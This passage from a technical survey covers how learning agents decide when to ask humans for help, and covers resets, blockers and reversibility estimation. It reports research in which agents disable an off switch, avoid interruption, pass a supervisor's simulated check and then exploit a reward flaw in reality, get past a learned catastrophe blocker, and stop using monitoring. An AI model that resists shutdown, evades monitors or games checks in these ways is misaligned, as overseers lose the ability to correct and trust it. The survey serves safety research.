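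If the robot is stuck with probability $p$, a call costs $c$, and the delay costs a further $w$ when the robot is stuck, then waiting until it is certain is better than calling at once when $p(w+c) < c$. Here that means when $p$ is below one third. If two more minutes of pushing would also do 20 units of damage, the limit falls to about 0.02, and the robot should call immediately.

Information usually arrives gradually. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses a software agent that can either search for a missing answer or put the question to a busy person. Once the question is in the queue, another search is worthwhile if it costs less than

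$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right),$$

where $q(k)$ is the chance that it succeeds after $k$ failures, $\eta$ is the fee for an answer, $1/a$ is the expected number of periods until the person is free, and $w$ is the cost of each period. The agent only has to count failures. If submitting a question is cheap, it should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. For a robot, that would mean calling early and continuing to try, provided that further attempts are safe and that it can cancel the call.

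### A price, a budget or a separate objective

The threshold $c/L$ applies to a single decision. A learning agent needs the cost of help in its objective, and the most direct way is to subtract a price for each query. With $Q_t = 1$ if the agent asks at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (R_t - c\,Q_t)\right].$$

Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, call a quantity of this kind the "costed return". Maximizing it requires no new learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) describes how to replace each action with two versions, one with an observation and one without, and include the cost in the reward. The difficulty is deciding how much task reward a minute of a person's time is worth.

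A budget of at most $B$ queries per period avoids that question. This suits a supervisor who can spare an hour a day, but the threshold for calling then depends on what else happens that day. Suppose the robot in the shared room may call ten times a day. On a day with six doubtful moments, each with $p = 0.05$, it can call every time, although each call costs 0.5 and prevents an average loss of only 0.25. On a day with thirty moments at $p = 0.4$, it has to let twenty pass without calling, and each of those loses 2 on average. An agent with a budget must also track how many calls remain and predict how many it will need.

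Some methods, such as the one in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), assign a cost to each query and also frame the whole task as learning under a constraint. The agent in that paper asks for help mainly when learning stagnates or gets worse.

The third option is to keep task reward and human cost as separate objectives. A designer can then see how much each reduction in human time lowers performance before choosing between policies. The agent still has to pick one action, and combining separate estimates can go wrong by selecting an action that neither ranks highest. Suppose one Q-function rates the actions *down*, *right* and *up* at 9, 0 and 5, and the other rates them at 0, 9 and 5. The sums are 9, 9 and 10, so the agent goes up.

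In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) saw this in a simulated grid. One Q-function favoured a safe path to the goal, and the other favoured a short cut that would end the cost of monitoring sooner. When the agent acted on their sum, it moved into a wall. When it chose its movements based on the task alone, it never made the detour to switch the monitoring off. Both failures come from learning the two values separately and are not a reason to avoid reporting two costs.

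### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that earn a reward at every step but see it only if they pay $c$. These agents query to get information, whereas a stuck robot usually calls to be rescued. A rule of the same form applies, and the agent should ask when the expected value of the information exceeds $c$. This value is harder to calculate than $pL$ because one answer can improve many later decisions.

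In the simplest version, the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. The best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. If a query isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile later, because without querying the agent learns nothing new and has less time left to use the answer.

An agent that looks only one query ahead stops asking too early. Suppose option A has succeeded in 12 of 20 observed trials and option B in 10 of 20. One more success would raise B's average only to 0.52, still below A's 0.6. No single answer can change the agent's choice, so it sees no value in asking, even though five successes in a row would raise B's average to 0.6. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many queries it would take to change the agent's choice, and compare the total cost of those queries with the expected loss from settling on the option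 that currently looks best.

Learning is also slower in the worst case when feedback has a cost. The loss over $n$ steps grows as $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million steps is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Some states are not worth a query. If every route passes through a corridor, knowing the corridor's reward cannot improve the choice of route. Methods that estimated the value of information for each state did better in a simulated corridor with a fork at the end, but in a plain chain of states they asked too often and did worse overall. When the penalty for each query was high, an agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain. The experiments were small and preliminary, and they used simulated answers instead of human supervisors.

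Krueger and colleagues also point out that keeping a person on call is itself costly, which a fixed price per query leaves out.

Whether a robot eventually stops asking for help depends on what is hidden from it. According to *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), an agent that lacks only the reward will query less and less as its estimates improve, but a hidden state is different. Even after years of practice, a robot may need to ask about the state, such as whether a mug has just slipped out of the camera's view.

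### When silence looks like approval

A person who is away gives no feedback, but the robot's behaviour still has consequences. Parisi and colleagues represent this with a *monitor*, a separate process that determines when the agent sees its reward. The agent must maximize the true reward, seen or unseen, plus the monitor's reward, which is usually negative. Some monitors are more complicated than a penalty for each query. To see its reward, the agent may have to press a button or move to a place where a sensor works.

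Agents using several different learning rules were tested in nine-cell grids. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, some versions had cells with a penalty of 10, and each monitored step deducted 0.2. An agent that counted unseen rewards as zero asked for monitoring only where it expected a positive reward, and it walked through the penalty cells unmonitored. An agent that updated only when it could see the reward kept asking for monitoring, because it never learned what to do without it.

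A *reward model* worked in all the grids. It kept a running average of the rewards seen for each action in each state, and the agent used that average whenever the true reward was hidden. The agent learned to avoid the penalties and to stop using monitoring that carried a negative reward. The accompanying proof assumes that no state is irreversible and that every reward is visible under some circumstances.

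*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that every reward be visible. Its agent assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen, but spends some episodes trying to see them. It beat the best earlier algorithm on 43 of 48 simulated benchmarks and matched it on the other five. Learning slowed sharply when the monitor revealed the reward only 5 per cent of the time. The paper's theory predicts this, since its bound on the number of poor steps doubles when the chance of seeing a reward halves.

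Neural networks let the agent estimate rewards in unfamiliar states, but those estimates can be wrong. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that waters plants. With a reward model, the robot soon learned to stop using monitoring, which carried a penalty. In another test, it could see rewards in only one half of the room, and it correctly watered plants in the other half too. But when the unmonitored half also contained cacti, which it should have left dry, it watered them about as often as the plants.

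A cautious version, which trained many reward models and optimized for the more pessimistic ones, watered unfamiliar plants up to five times less often. So when an agent stops asking for help, it may have learned its task, or it may be confidently wrong in situations nobody has checked.

### When help becomes part of the lesson

Interventions can also unintentionally change what an agent learns. Suppose the mug falls, a person puts it back, and the replay buffer stores this as an ordinary step. The fall then appears to lead straight back to the starting state. In the earlier example, that state was worth about 0.37 under a competent policy, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the state with the mug on the floor is worth about 0.36. The agent has almost no reason to hold on to the mug. If the mug is in an awkward position, dropping it may even be the quickest way to get it into a better one.

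A penalty on resets corrects this, but it can also be too high. If the agent has to request the reset and loses 0.5 reward for doing so, a call after a fall is worth $0.36 - 0.5 = -0.14$. Not calling is worth zero, so the agent will leave the mug on the floor. RLIF, a method for physical robots covered in a later section, deliberately treats a person's intervention as a negative reward.

Rewarding requests for help creates the opposite incentive. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains a language model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real obstacle and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On these rewards alone, a question has a positive expected reward if its chance of being relevant is above one in four. Such a reward would be risky for a robot that can create its own obstacles, because the robot could earn reward by asking for help with a mug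 it had knocked over.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask how a person could interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. They describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner wants the boxes from outside.

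Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. *Q-learning* moves its estimate for an action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward plus the value of the best next action. *Sarsa* moves it towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the next action the agent actually took. If a person forced that action, its value enters the estimate.

In their smallest example, which has a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can repeat a sheltered action worth 0.9 or take an exposed action worth 1 that leads to a second state. There it can earn another 1, but half the time a person interrupts and forces an action worth 0. A similar case would be a robot arm that can work either in the middle of a table or near the edge, where a supervisor often stops it.

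Without interruptions, the best policy has a value of 2 from either state. Q-learning therefore gives the exposed action a value of $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ and the sheltered one a value of $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$. For Sarsa, the second state has a value of at most 2 when nobody interrupts and at most 1 when somebody does, so at most 1.5 on average. The exposed action then has a value of at most $1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.75$, which is less than the 1.8 from repeating the sheltered action.

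| Learning rule | Exposed action | Sheltered action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | Exposed |
| Sarsa | At most 1.75 | 1.8 | Sheltered |

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually behaves as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa does not, but a small change to its update makes it do so. The changed update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the person forced.

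The proof requires that there be no irreversible states and that the agent sometimes ignore the stop button so that it keeps exploring. Both conditions are awkward for robots. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, with its constant set to 1, the agent still ignores the button 7 per cent of the time after a million steps.

### Ignoring the supervisor, and ignoring damage

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any case where the executed action differs from the one the policy chose. It compared Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa, the corrected version of Sarsa and *evolution strategies*, which test variants of a whole policy and favour those that receive the most reward.

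In one simulated task, the agent could disable an off switch that might stop it. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random. In a third, it could exploit a flaw in its reward, either in a simulation or in reality. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor simulated its policy and stopped the agent if it exploited the flaw there.

| Learning rule | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor | Reward |
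|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and corrected Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the flaw in reality and gets stopped | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation, exploits the flaw in reality | 3 |

All 100 training runs under the supervisor gave the same results. The agents that earned the least reward were arguably the best to have, because their misbehaviour was visible. Evolution strategies found a policy that passed the supervisor's test and then did what the test was meant to prevent.

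The agents that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky. A learning rule that leaves out the effect of a supervisor's corrections also leaves out the effect of a worn motor, since both change what the robot does after the policy has chosen an action. A robot trained with such a rule would not learn to protect its motors from wear.

Q-learning ignores a change to the robot's action if engineers log the action the robot executed. If they log the policy's command instead, Q-learning treats the change as a property of the world and takes it into account. Engineers could therefore log executed actions when a person takes over and commands when a motor slips. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the change depends only on the policy's choice in the current state, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

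## Simulated experiments on replacing the person who resets or blocks

A person supervising a learning robot blocks dangerous actions and resets the scene between attempts. Researchers have tried to automate both jobs, mostly in simulation, where mistakes break nothing and a reset takes a single command. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2022, and work from 2025 and 2026 has changed some of the conclusions.

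### Blocking by hand, then by classifier

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn a task without making a single serious mistake. In their scheme, a person sees every screen of a video game and the action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. A classifier, the *Blocker*, learns to imitate the person from records of each screen, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. Once the Blocker does well on examples it has not trained on, it replaces the person and checks every action from then on.

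Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers declared certain outcomes forbidden. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Changing the agent's action at the last moment is enough to avert any of these, so the overseer needs no skill at the game. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent for 4.5 hours with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set its threshold low enough that it also blocked some harmless actions, because letting a catastrophe through was the worse error.

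Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agent still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents not used in its training, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Results were worse in Road Runner. The game has a flaw that lets a player who dies at the right moment repeat part of the first level and earn more points there than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it, in a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

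The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. After retraining, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. That is one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight, but the agent still died once every 10,000 frames. When the forbidden outcome earns a reward, ordinary exploration leads the agent to the Blocker's mistakes. Some of those mistakes came from the human overseers' own errors. A later section covers how reliably people keep watch.

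### Why a penalty alone did not work

As a comparison, Saunders and colleagues tested the simpler approach of letting the agent make mistakes and penalising it heavily for them. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the best score any agent achieved, so a mistake always outweighed any gain. The agent made far fewer mistakes than one without oversight, but it never stopped making them.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong attempted a forbidden action while the Blocker was there to stop it. They then switched off further learning, random choice, or both.

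| Attempts per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its likeliest action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. The likely cause is *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains almost no examples of the zone, so updates that improve the rest of its play gradually overwrite what it learned about avoiding it. In the agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of a forbidden action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Such an agent eventually tries the action again, is penalized and relearns to avoid it, and a robot arm could break a mug each time this happens.

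A Blocker avoids the problem because it is trained separately from the agent. But for the same reason, it has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning.

### The price of watching

Saunders and colleagues are unusual in putting a figure on the time a person spends watching. If $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ the number of observations the person sees for each such example, the oversight takes

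$$H = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and looked at 166 observations for every one that mattered. Finding 120 that mattered took some 20,000 observations and about 4.4 hours, nearly all of it spent monitoring.

In the formula, $\rho$ rises as the agent improves, because catastrophes become rarer and each hour of watching yields fewer examples. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, teaching even a rule as simple as "stay away from the bottom of the screen" with the same 120 examples would have required 110 days of round-the-clock watching, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts.

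Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and many ledges to fall from. Learning algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and the researchers estimated that human oversight would take a year or more. At 0.8 seconds a frame, 100 million frames would take two and a half years of continuous oversight.

They suggest several ways to shorten the work. The agent could look for catastrophes early on, while somebody is there to block them. Or the person could take a break while the agent is on familiar ground and come back when it approaches something new. Such breaks would require a detector that never mistakes a new danger for a familiar situation, the same demanding condition that the theorems about mentors rely on. In a variant, the program automatically blocks any unfamiliar action and sends it to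 a person to judge later. Nobody would have to stand ready, but the agent couldn't take the action until the person had judged it.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) kept the labelling short by making near-accidents common. They sometimes started the simulated robot close to an obstacle, and they hid the collision penalty from it so that it would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon. Labelling took about three hours on the simpler tasks and five on a four-legged walker, at roughly a tenth of a second per label. With a physical robot, someone would have to set up the near-accidents.

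Xu and colleagues mainly studied dangers that must be foreseen. In one task, a puck slides towards a target and must not enter a forbidden area. In an easy version it can stop at once, but in a harder one it needs about 13 steps to brake from full speed. A Blocker that judges only the next action worked in the easy version but failed in the harder one, because by the time an action looked dangerous it was too late to brake. Their method runs the current policy several steps ahead in a learned model of the world, and a planner takes over if the Blocker flags any of the predicted steps. This nearly eliminated catastrophes in both versions. The look-ahead has to be long enough, so a designer must know roughly how early the danger can be detected.

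### Labels from the order of events

Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate reversibility from the order of events, so they need no human labels. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the contrasting example of a rubber ball. It bounces back up, so two moments picked at random are equally likely to have occurred in either order.

Let $\psi(s,s')$ be the probability that $s'$ comes after $s$ in a recording that contains both. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, its score is

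$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\psi(s',s)\right],$$

the chance of seeing the old state after the new one. Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi_\pi(s,a),$$

where $\phi_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent returns to $s$ under its current policy $\pi$. A score near zero therefore means that this agent rarely undoes the action.

To learn $\psi$, the program picks two observations from the same recording, no more than a fixed number of steps apart, and shuffles them. A network learns to predict which came first, with the timestamps as labels. An agent can use the trained network in two ways. *Reversibility-Aware Exploration* (RAE) penalizes steps that look irreversible, but the agent can still take one if the reward is high enough. *Reversibility-Aware Control* (RAC) rejects such actions and draws again until one passes. RAC filters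 actions as a Blocker does, but doesn't require a person to watch the agent first.

One simulated test used a cart that balances a pole, with the limit on each attempt raised from 200 to 50,000 steps. RAC learned from recordings of random behaviour that lasted 20 steps on average. With a suitable threshold, it kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps, even though the actions it filtered were random. Two standard learning algorithms reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In a small simulated world where grass turns brown if the agent steps on it, an agent with RAC reached its goal without spoiling any grass during training, but it learned more slowly.

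Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, is a harder test. Only about 1 per cent of actions are irreversible, but they can make a level unsolvable. RAE helped an existing agent solve nearly all of 1,000 levels. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require an irreversible push, which a strict filter would block but a penalty still permits.

One way the method can fail is through its dependence on how the agent behaves. If every recording shows an arm carrying a mug from the table to the coaster and ends there, the table always comes before the coaster, so putting the mug down looks irreversible even though the arm could easily pick it up again. To reduce this risk, Grinsztajn and colleagues assume that the agent's policy keeps changing and stays somewhat random.

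Human help can cause the opposite error, much as it can distort Q-values. If the recording continues after a person puts a fallen mug back, the fall looks reversible. To prevent this, engineers would have to cut the recording at every reset.

The mathematical guarantee also weakens quickly when an action takes many steps to undo. If the agent takes every available action with probability at least $\rho_a$, an action that can be undone in $K$ steps has a score of at least $\rho_a^K/2$. One Sokoban push in the paper takes 17 moves to undo, so with $\rho_a = 0.025$ the lower limit on its score is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic amount of data. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the estimates on Sokoban were still accurate.

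*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the fixed time window for missing returns that take longer than the window, and the use of one threshold for all situations for needing retuning in each environment. It replaces the network with a running estimate of reversibility over an adjustable number of steps, and adds an explicit rollback. A physical robot has no comparable way to undo damage such as a broken glass.

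### A second policy that undoes the first

A robot that can recognise irreversible steps still needs the scene reset after an ordinary attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies side by side. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to restore the scene. The reset policy's reward is high in states that resemble the start.

The reset policy also acts as a safety check. Before each forward action, the program looks up the reset policy's Q-value for it. If

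$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min},$$

the action doesn't happen and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an *early abort*. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the Q-value is the probability that the reset will succeed. A threshold of 0.4 then rules out any action with less than a 40 per cent chance of a way back. This resembles the $\delta$-safe exploration of Moldovan and Abbeel, with a learned estimate in place of a prior map. As the reset policy improves, the agent may go further. Only after the reset policy has failed $N$ times in a row does the program request a *hard reset*, the kind a person would have to perform on a physical robot.

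In a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78 per cent without lengthening training. Eysenbach and colleagues then compared the method with ordinary training, which uses a hard reset after every episode. On a task where an arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, the method learned more slowly but reached the same reward with half the hard resets. A simulated runner on a 14-metre cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a much higher reward, probably because it spent less time at the bottom of the cliff.

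A separate test on the puck task measured the trade-off, described earlier, in how many failed attempts to allow. Allowing one led to 64 per cent fewer hard resets than ordinary training. Allowing four cut the remaining resets by a factor of 2.5, for a total reduction of about 86 per cent, while the reward fell by less than a quarter.

The safety check depends on accurate Q-values. With a single Q-function, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets, so most of the experiments combined 20 Q-functions. Even with 20, the agent cannot recognise a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one, so some early accidents are unavoidable. The method also assumes that at least one successful outcome can be undone, so it cannot be used for welding.

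A reset policy is useful even in tasks where the agent can't make an irreversible mistake. In one task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Without a reset policy, it caught the ball once and then kept it in the cup, since this earned the maximum reward at every step, so it never practised catching the ball from below.

Halving the number of resets does not necessarily halve the cost. Eysenbach and colleagues treat all hard resets as equal, though they acknowledge that a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary training requires 100 resets, of which 98 cost half a unit each and two, which involve broken glasses, cost 40 units each, for a total of 129. A method that needs only 50 resets but still breaks two glasses costs 104, a saving of 19 per cent. The experiments also don't measure how long a person would have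 to stay nearby, since the simulator carries out each hard reset as soon as the program triggers it.

*ReBound* (2026), which trained real and simulated cars to drive fast, points out that when both policies train at once, the time a reset takes keeps changing as the reset policy learns, so the driving policy has to keep adapting. It also found that the common practice of ending an episode at a collision adds a hidden penalty, because the calculation counts all later reward as zero even though the car can get back on the track and earn more.

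### When resets become rare

EARL, a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues published in 2021, tests learning when help comes only every few hours. They first lengthened the interval between resets for a standard algorithm from 1,000 steps to as many as 200,000. A simulated runner performed much worse with the longer intervals, although it could in principle run for ever. Each Q-value depends on the estimate for the next state, so over a very long run errors pass along a long chain of estimates. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps fixed the problem for the runner. It did not help a simulated fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish must leave the target before it can practise reaching it again.

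The benchmark has six tasks and provides a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, or about every three to eleven hours at ten steps a second. The next table gives the final policy's success (maximum 1) on three of the tasks. All methods started with a few demonstrations.

| Method | Between attempts | Mug to coaster | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, rare resets | Keeps pursuing the task | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
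| Forward and reset policies | Returns to the start | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 |
| R3L | Seeks unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0 |
| VaPRL | Moves to gradually harder starting points | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0 |
| MEDAL | Returns to states from the demonstrations | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Standard algorithm, frequent resets | Simulator resets the scene | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The peg task is difficult because the arm can push the peg into places where it is hard to retrieve. Frequent resets solve the problem in the simulator. On a physical arm, a 200-step attempt would last 20 seconds, so 100,000 steps would take less than three hours of practice and require 500 resets. If each reset took half a minute, a person would spend over four hours resetting.

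Practice without frequent resets can also make a policy less sensitive to where it starts. When Sharma and colleagues tested the final mug policies from starting positions all over the table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37 per cent of its performance, compared with 14 per cent for the forward-and-reset method and 2 per cent for VaPRL. An agent that has to start each attempt where the last one ended sees more of the table during training.

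MEDAL comes from Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the starting position is not the best place to return to. An agent that sometimes begins with the peg already near the hole finds the reward more easily than one that always begins with the peg on the table. A classifier $C$ therefore learns to tell states in the demonstrations from states that the backward policy reaches, and the backward policy receives the reward

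$$-\log\left(1 - C(s')\right),$$

which is large when the new state $s'$ looks like part of a demonstration. This keeps the agent close to the path that leads to success.

On the peg task, MEDAL succeeded 40 per cent of the time, while every other method with rare resets failed completely. This figure is imprecise, because it is an average of five runs with a standard error of 16 percentage points. It is also far below the 100 per cent achieved with frequent resets. MEDAL needs a person to provide demonstrations, and the experiments don't count that person's time. Xie and colleagues later compared PAINT with both MEDAL and RAE.

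*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a survey, notes that EARL keeps some external resets and so leaves open how robots would learn without any. Resetting at a fixed time saves labor because nobody has to watch the robot. But if the peg becomes irretrievable ten minutes after a reset, the robot learns almost nothing until the next one.

### Resets help even when nothing is irreversible

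In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) removed all resets from five simulated tasks in which the agent can always recover. Four standard algorithms mostly did much worse without resets than with random resets, which had a probability between one in 100 and one in 10,000 per step.

One reason was weak exploration. A humanoid that had to stand up stayed in the same low position for long periods, although it could physically leave it. A reset would have moved it, and with random resets, one algorithm's advantage over random behaviour roughly tripled on this task.

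A second cause was the size of the space the agent could wander into. A simulated swimmer measured one of its angles as a running total, so each further turn produced numbers the agent had never seen. Wan and colleagues rewrote the angles to stay within a single turn, without changing the physics. Three of the four algorithms then improved by 347 to 1,608 per cent without any resets. Some of the apparent need for a person can therefore come from how engineers describe the robot's state.

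Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, also found that resets speed up learning. In small tasks, resets did this without changing the solution the agent eventually reached. A robot trained without resets may therefore learn more slowly, even if it never drops anything.

### Pretrained robots and the value of a well-timed reset

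Many robots now start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and has already learned from many demonstrations. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation whether such a robot copes better with rare resets, using two models and 16 tasks of putting an object on a plate or other receptacle. Each attempt lasts 80 steps, and without a reset it begins with the objects where the previous attempt left them.

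Both models reached 65 per cent success after training with a reset before every attempt. They reached 37 and 25 per cent with a reset every 320 steps, and 0 and 2 per cent with one every 2,560 steps (a little over four minutes at ten steps a second).

Pretraining caused part of the trouble, because the demonstrations usually began with the arm in the same pose and the models did poorly from any other. Moving the arm back between attempts requires no person, and it raised one model's success by 25 percentage points with a reset every 320 steps and by 10 points with one every 2,560. The objects were a harder problem because they drifted further apart until some were out of the arm's reach, after which every attempt earned no reward. Resetting often early in training and rarely later raised success from 14 to 40 per cent.

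The largest gain came from a simple script that checked between attempts whether any object had fallen off the table or was out of reach, and reset the scene if so. Success rose from 14 to 64 per cent, almost as high as with a reset before every attempt. A learned reset policy based on *Leave no Trace* did no better than a fixed schedule. It had to learn a second task as hard as the original, and could get the scene stuck while doing so. The script still performed best when every method was allowed 1,000 resets, so its advantage did not come only from using more resets.

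This is strong evidence that calling at the right moment helps, but the script had access to every object's exact position, which a physical robot would have to estimate from camera images. A real detector would miss some calls and raise false alarms, and CRONOS does not measure how much these errors would reduce the gain.

Instead of training a reset policy, researchers can have an AI system write the reset routine. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents combine existing software for recognising objects and planning movements into routines for a physical robot. One routine finds a graphics card on a motherboard, pulls it out, checks the grip by the force on the gripper, and carries the card to a parking position. The routines can detect failures and try again. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses vision-language models to run the practice loop. Such systems could take over many ordinary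 resets, although a fixed arm cannot fetch a card that has fallen out of reach.

The agent could also decide when to request a reset. Wan and colleagues tested this by giving standard algorithms control over resets and penalising them for each one. In some cases, the resulting policies barely beat random behaviour in the same tasks with automatic resets, or did worse. But in the versions where a fall triggered the reset automatically, agents given a higher penalty fell less often and sometimes earned more reward overall.

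## An agent that learns when it is stuck and asks for help

In the tests by Wan and colleagues, agents that controlled their own resets and were penalized for each one often did poorly. Xie and colleagues had tried a different method in 2022, called PAINT (*proactive agent interventions*). A separate network, the *reversibility classifier*, estimates whether the robot can still get back to its starting states, and the agent requests a reset when the estimate is low. Because this rule is fixed, the agent does not have to learn what a reset is worth. During learning, it also uses the estimate to avoid states it cannot leave.

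When the agent calls for help, a person resets the scene and answers a few yes-or-no questions about what has happened since the last reset. The classifier learns from these answers, which serve as reversibility labels. By design, nobody has to watch the agent between calls.

Xie and colleagues judge methods mainly by what they achieve per reset. If $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ interventions and $\pi^*$ the best possible policy, a good method keeps

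$$\sum_{k} \left[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\right]$$

small. This measure counts resets and leaves out both the labels and the time a person spends watching.

### A fixed value for states with no way back

Let $g(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is reversible and 0 if it is not. PAINT changes the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } g(s') = 1,\\ r_{\min} - \epsilon & \text{if } g(s') = 0,\end{cases}$$

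where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward the task can give and $\epsilon$ is an extra penalty. A robot in an irreversible state stays among irreversible states until somebody comes, so it would collect $r_{\min} - \epsilon$ at every later step. The discounted sum of these rewards is $(r_{\min}-\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. Since this sum is known in advance, the agent doesn't have to learn it, and PAINT moves the Q-value towards

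$$g(s')\left(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]\right) + \left(1-g(s')\right)\frac{r_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the mug task, the lowest reward is 0 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, any action that sends the mug over the edge gets a target of −10. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the fall before its first success, whereas an ordinary agent would have no reason to avoid it until then.

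The fixed target also solves the problem described earlier, which arises when the replay buffer stores a rescue as an ordinary step. PAINT's target for the fall doesn't include the value of any later state, so the rescue can't raise the target.

Xie and colleagues proved that when the outcome of every action is certain, every action that keeps the robot among reversible states has a Q-value at least $\epsilon$ higher than every action that doesn't. Their version for uncertain outcomes is much weaker. With a discount factor of 0.99, it applies only if the safer action is more than a hundred times as likely as the dangerous one to end in a reversible state. It therefore doesn't cover an action that drops the mug one time in five, although a robot should avoid such an action. The required penalty $\epsilon$ can also be large. If the safer action always ends in a reversible state and the dangerous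 one does so 0.5 per cent of the time, $\epsilon$ must exceed the whole range of the reward, whereas the experiments set it to 0.1 or zero.

### The classifier and the call

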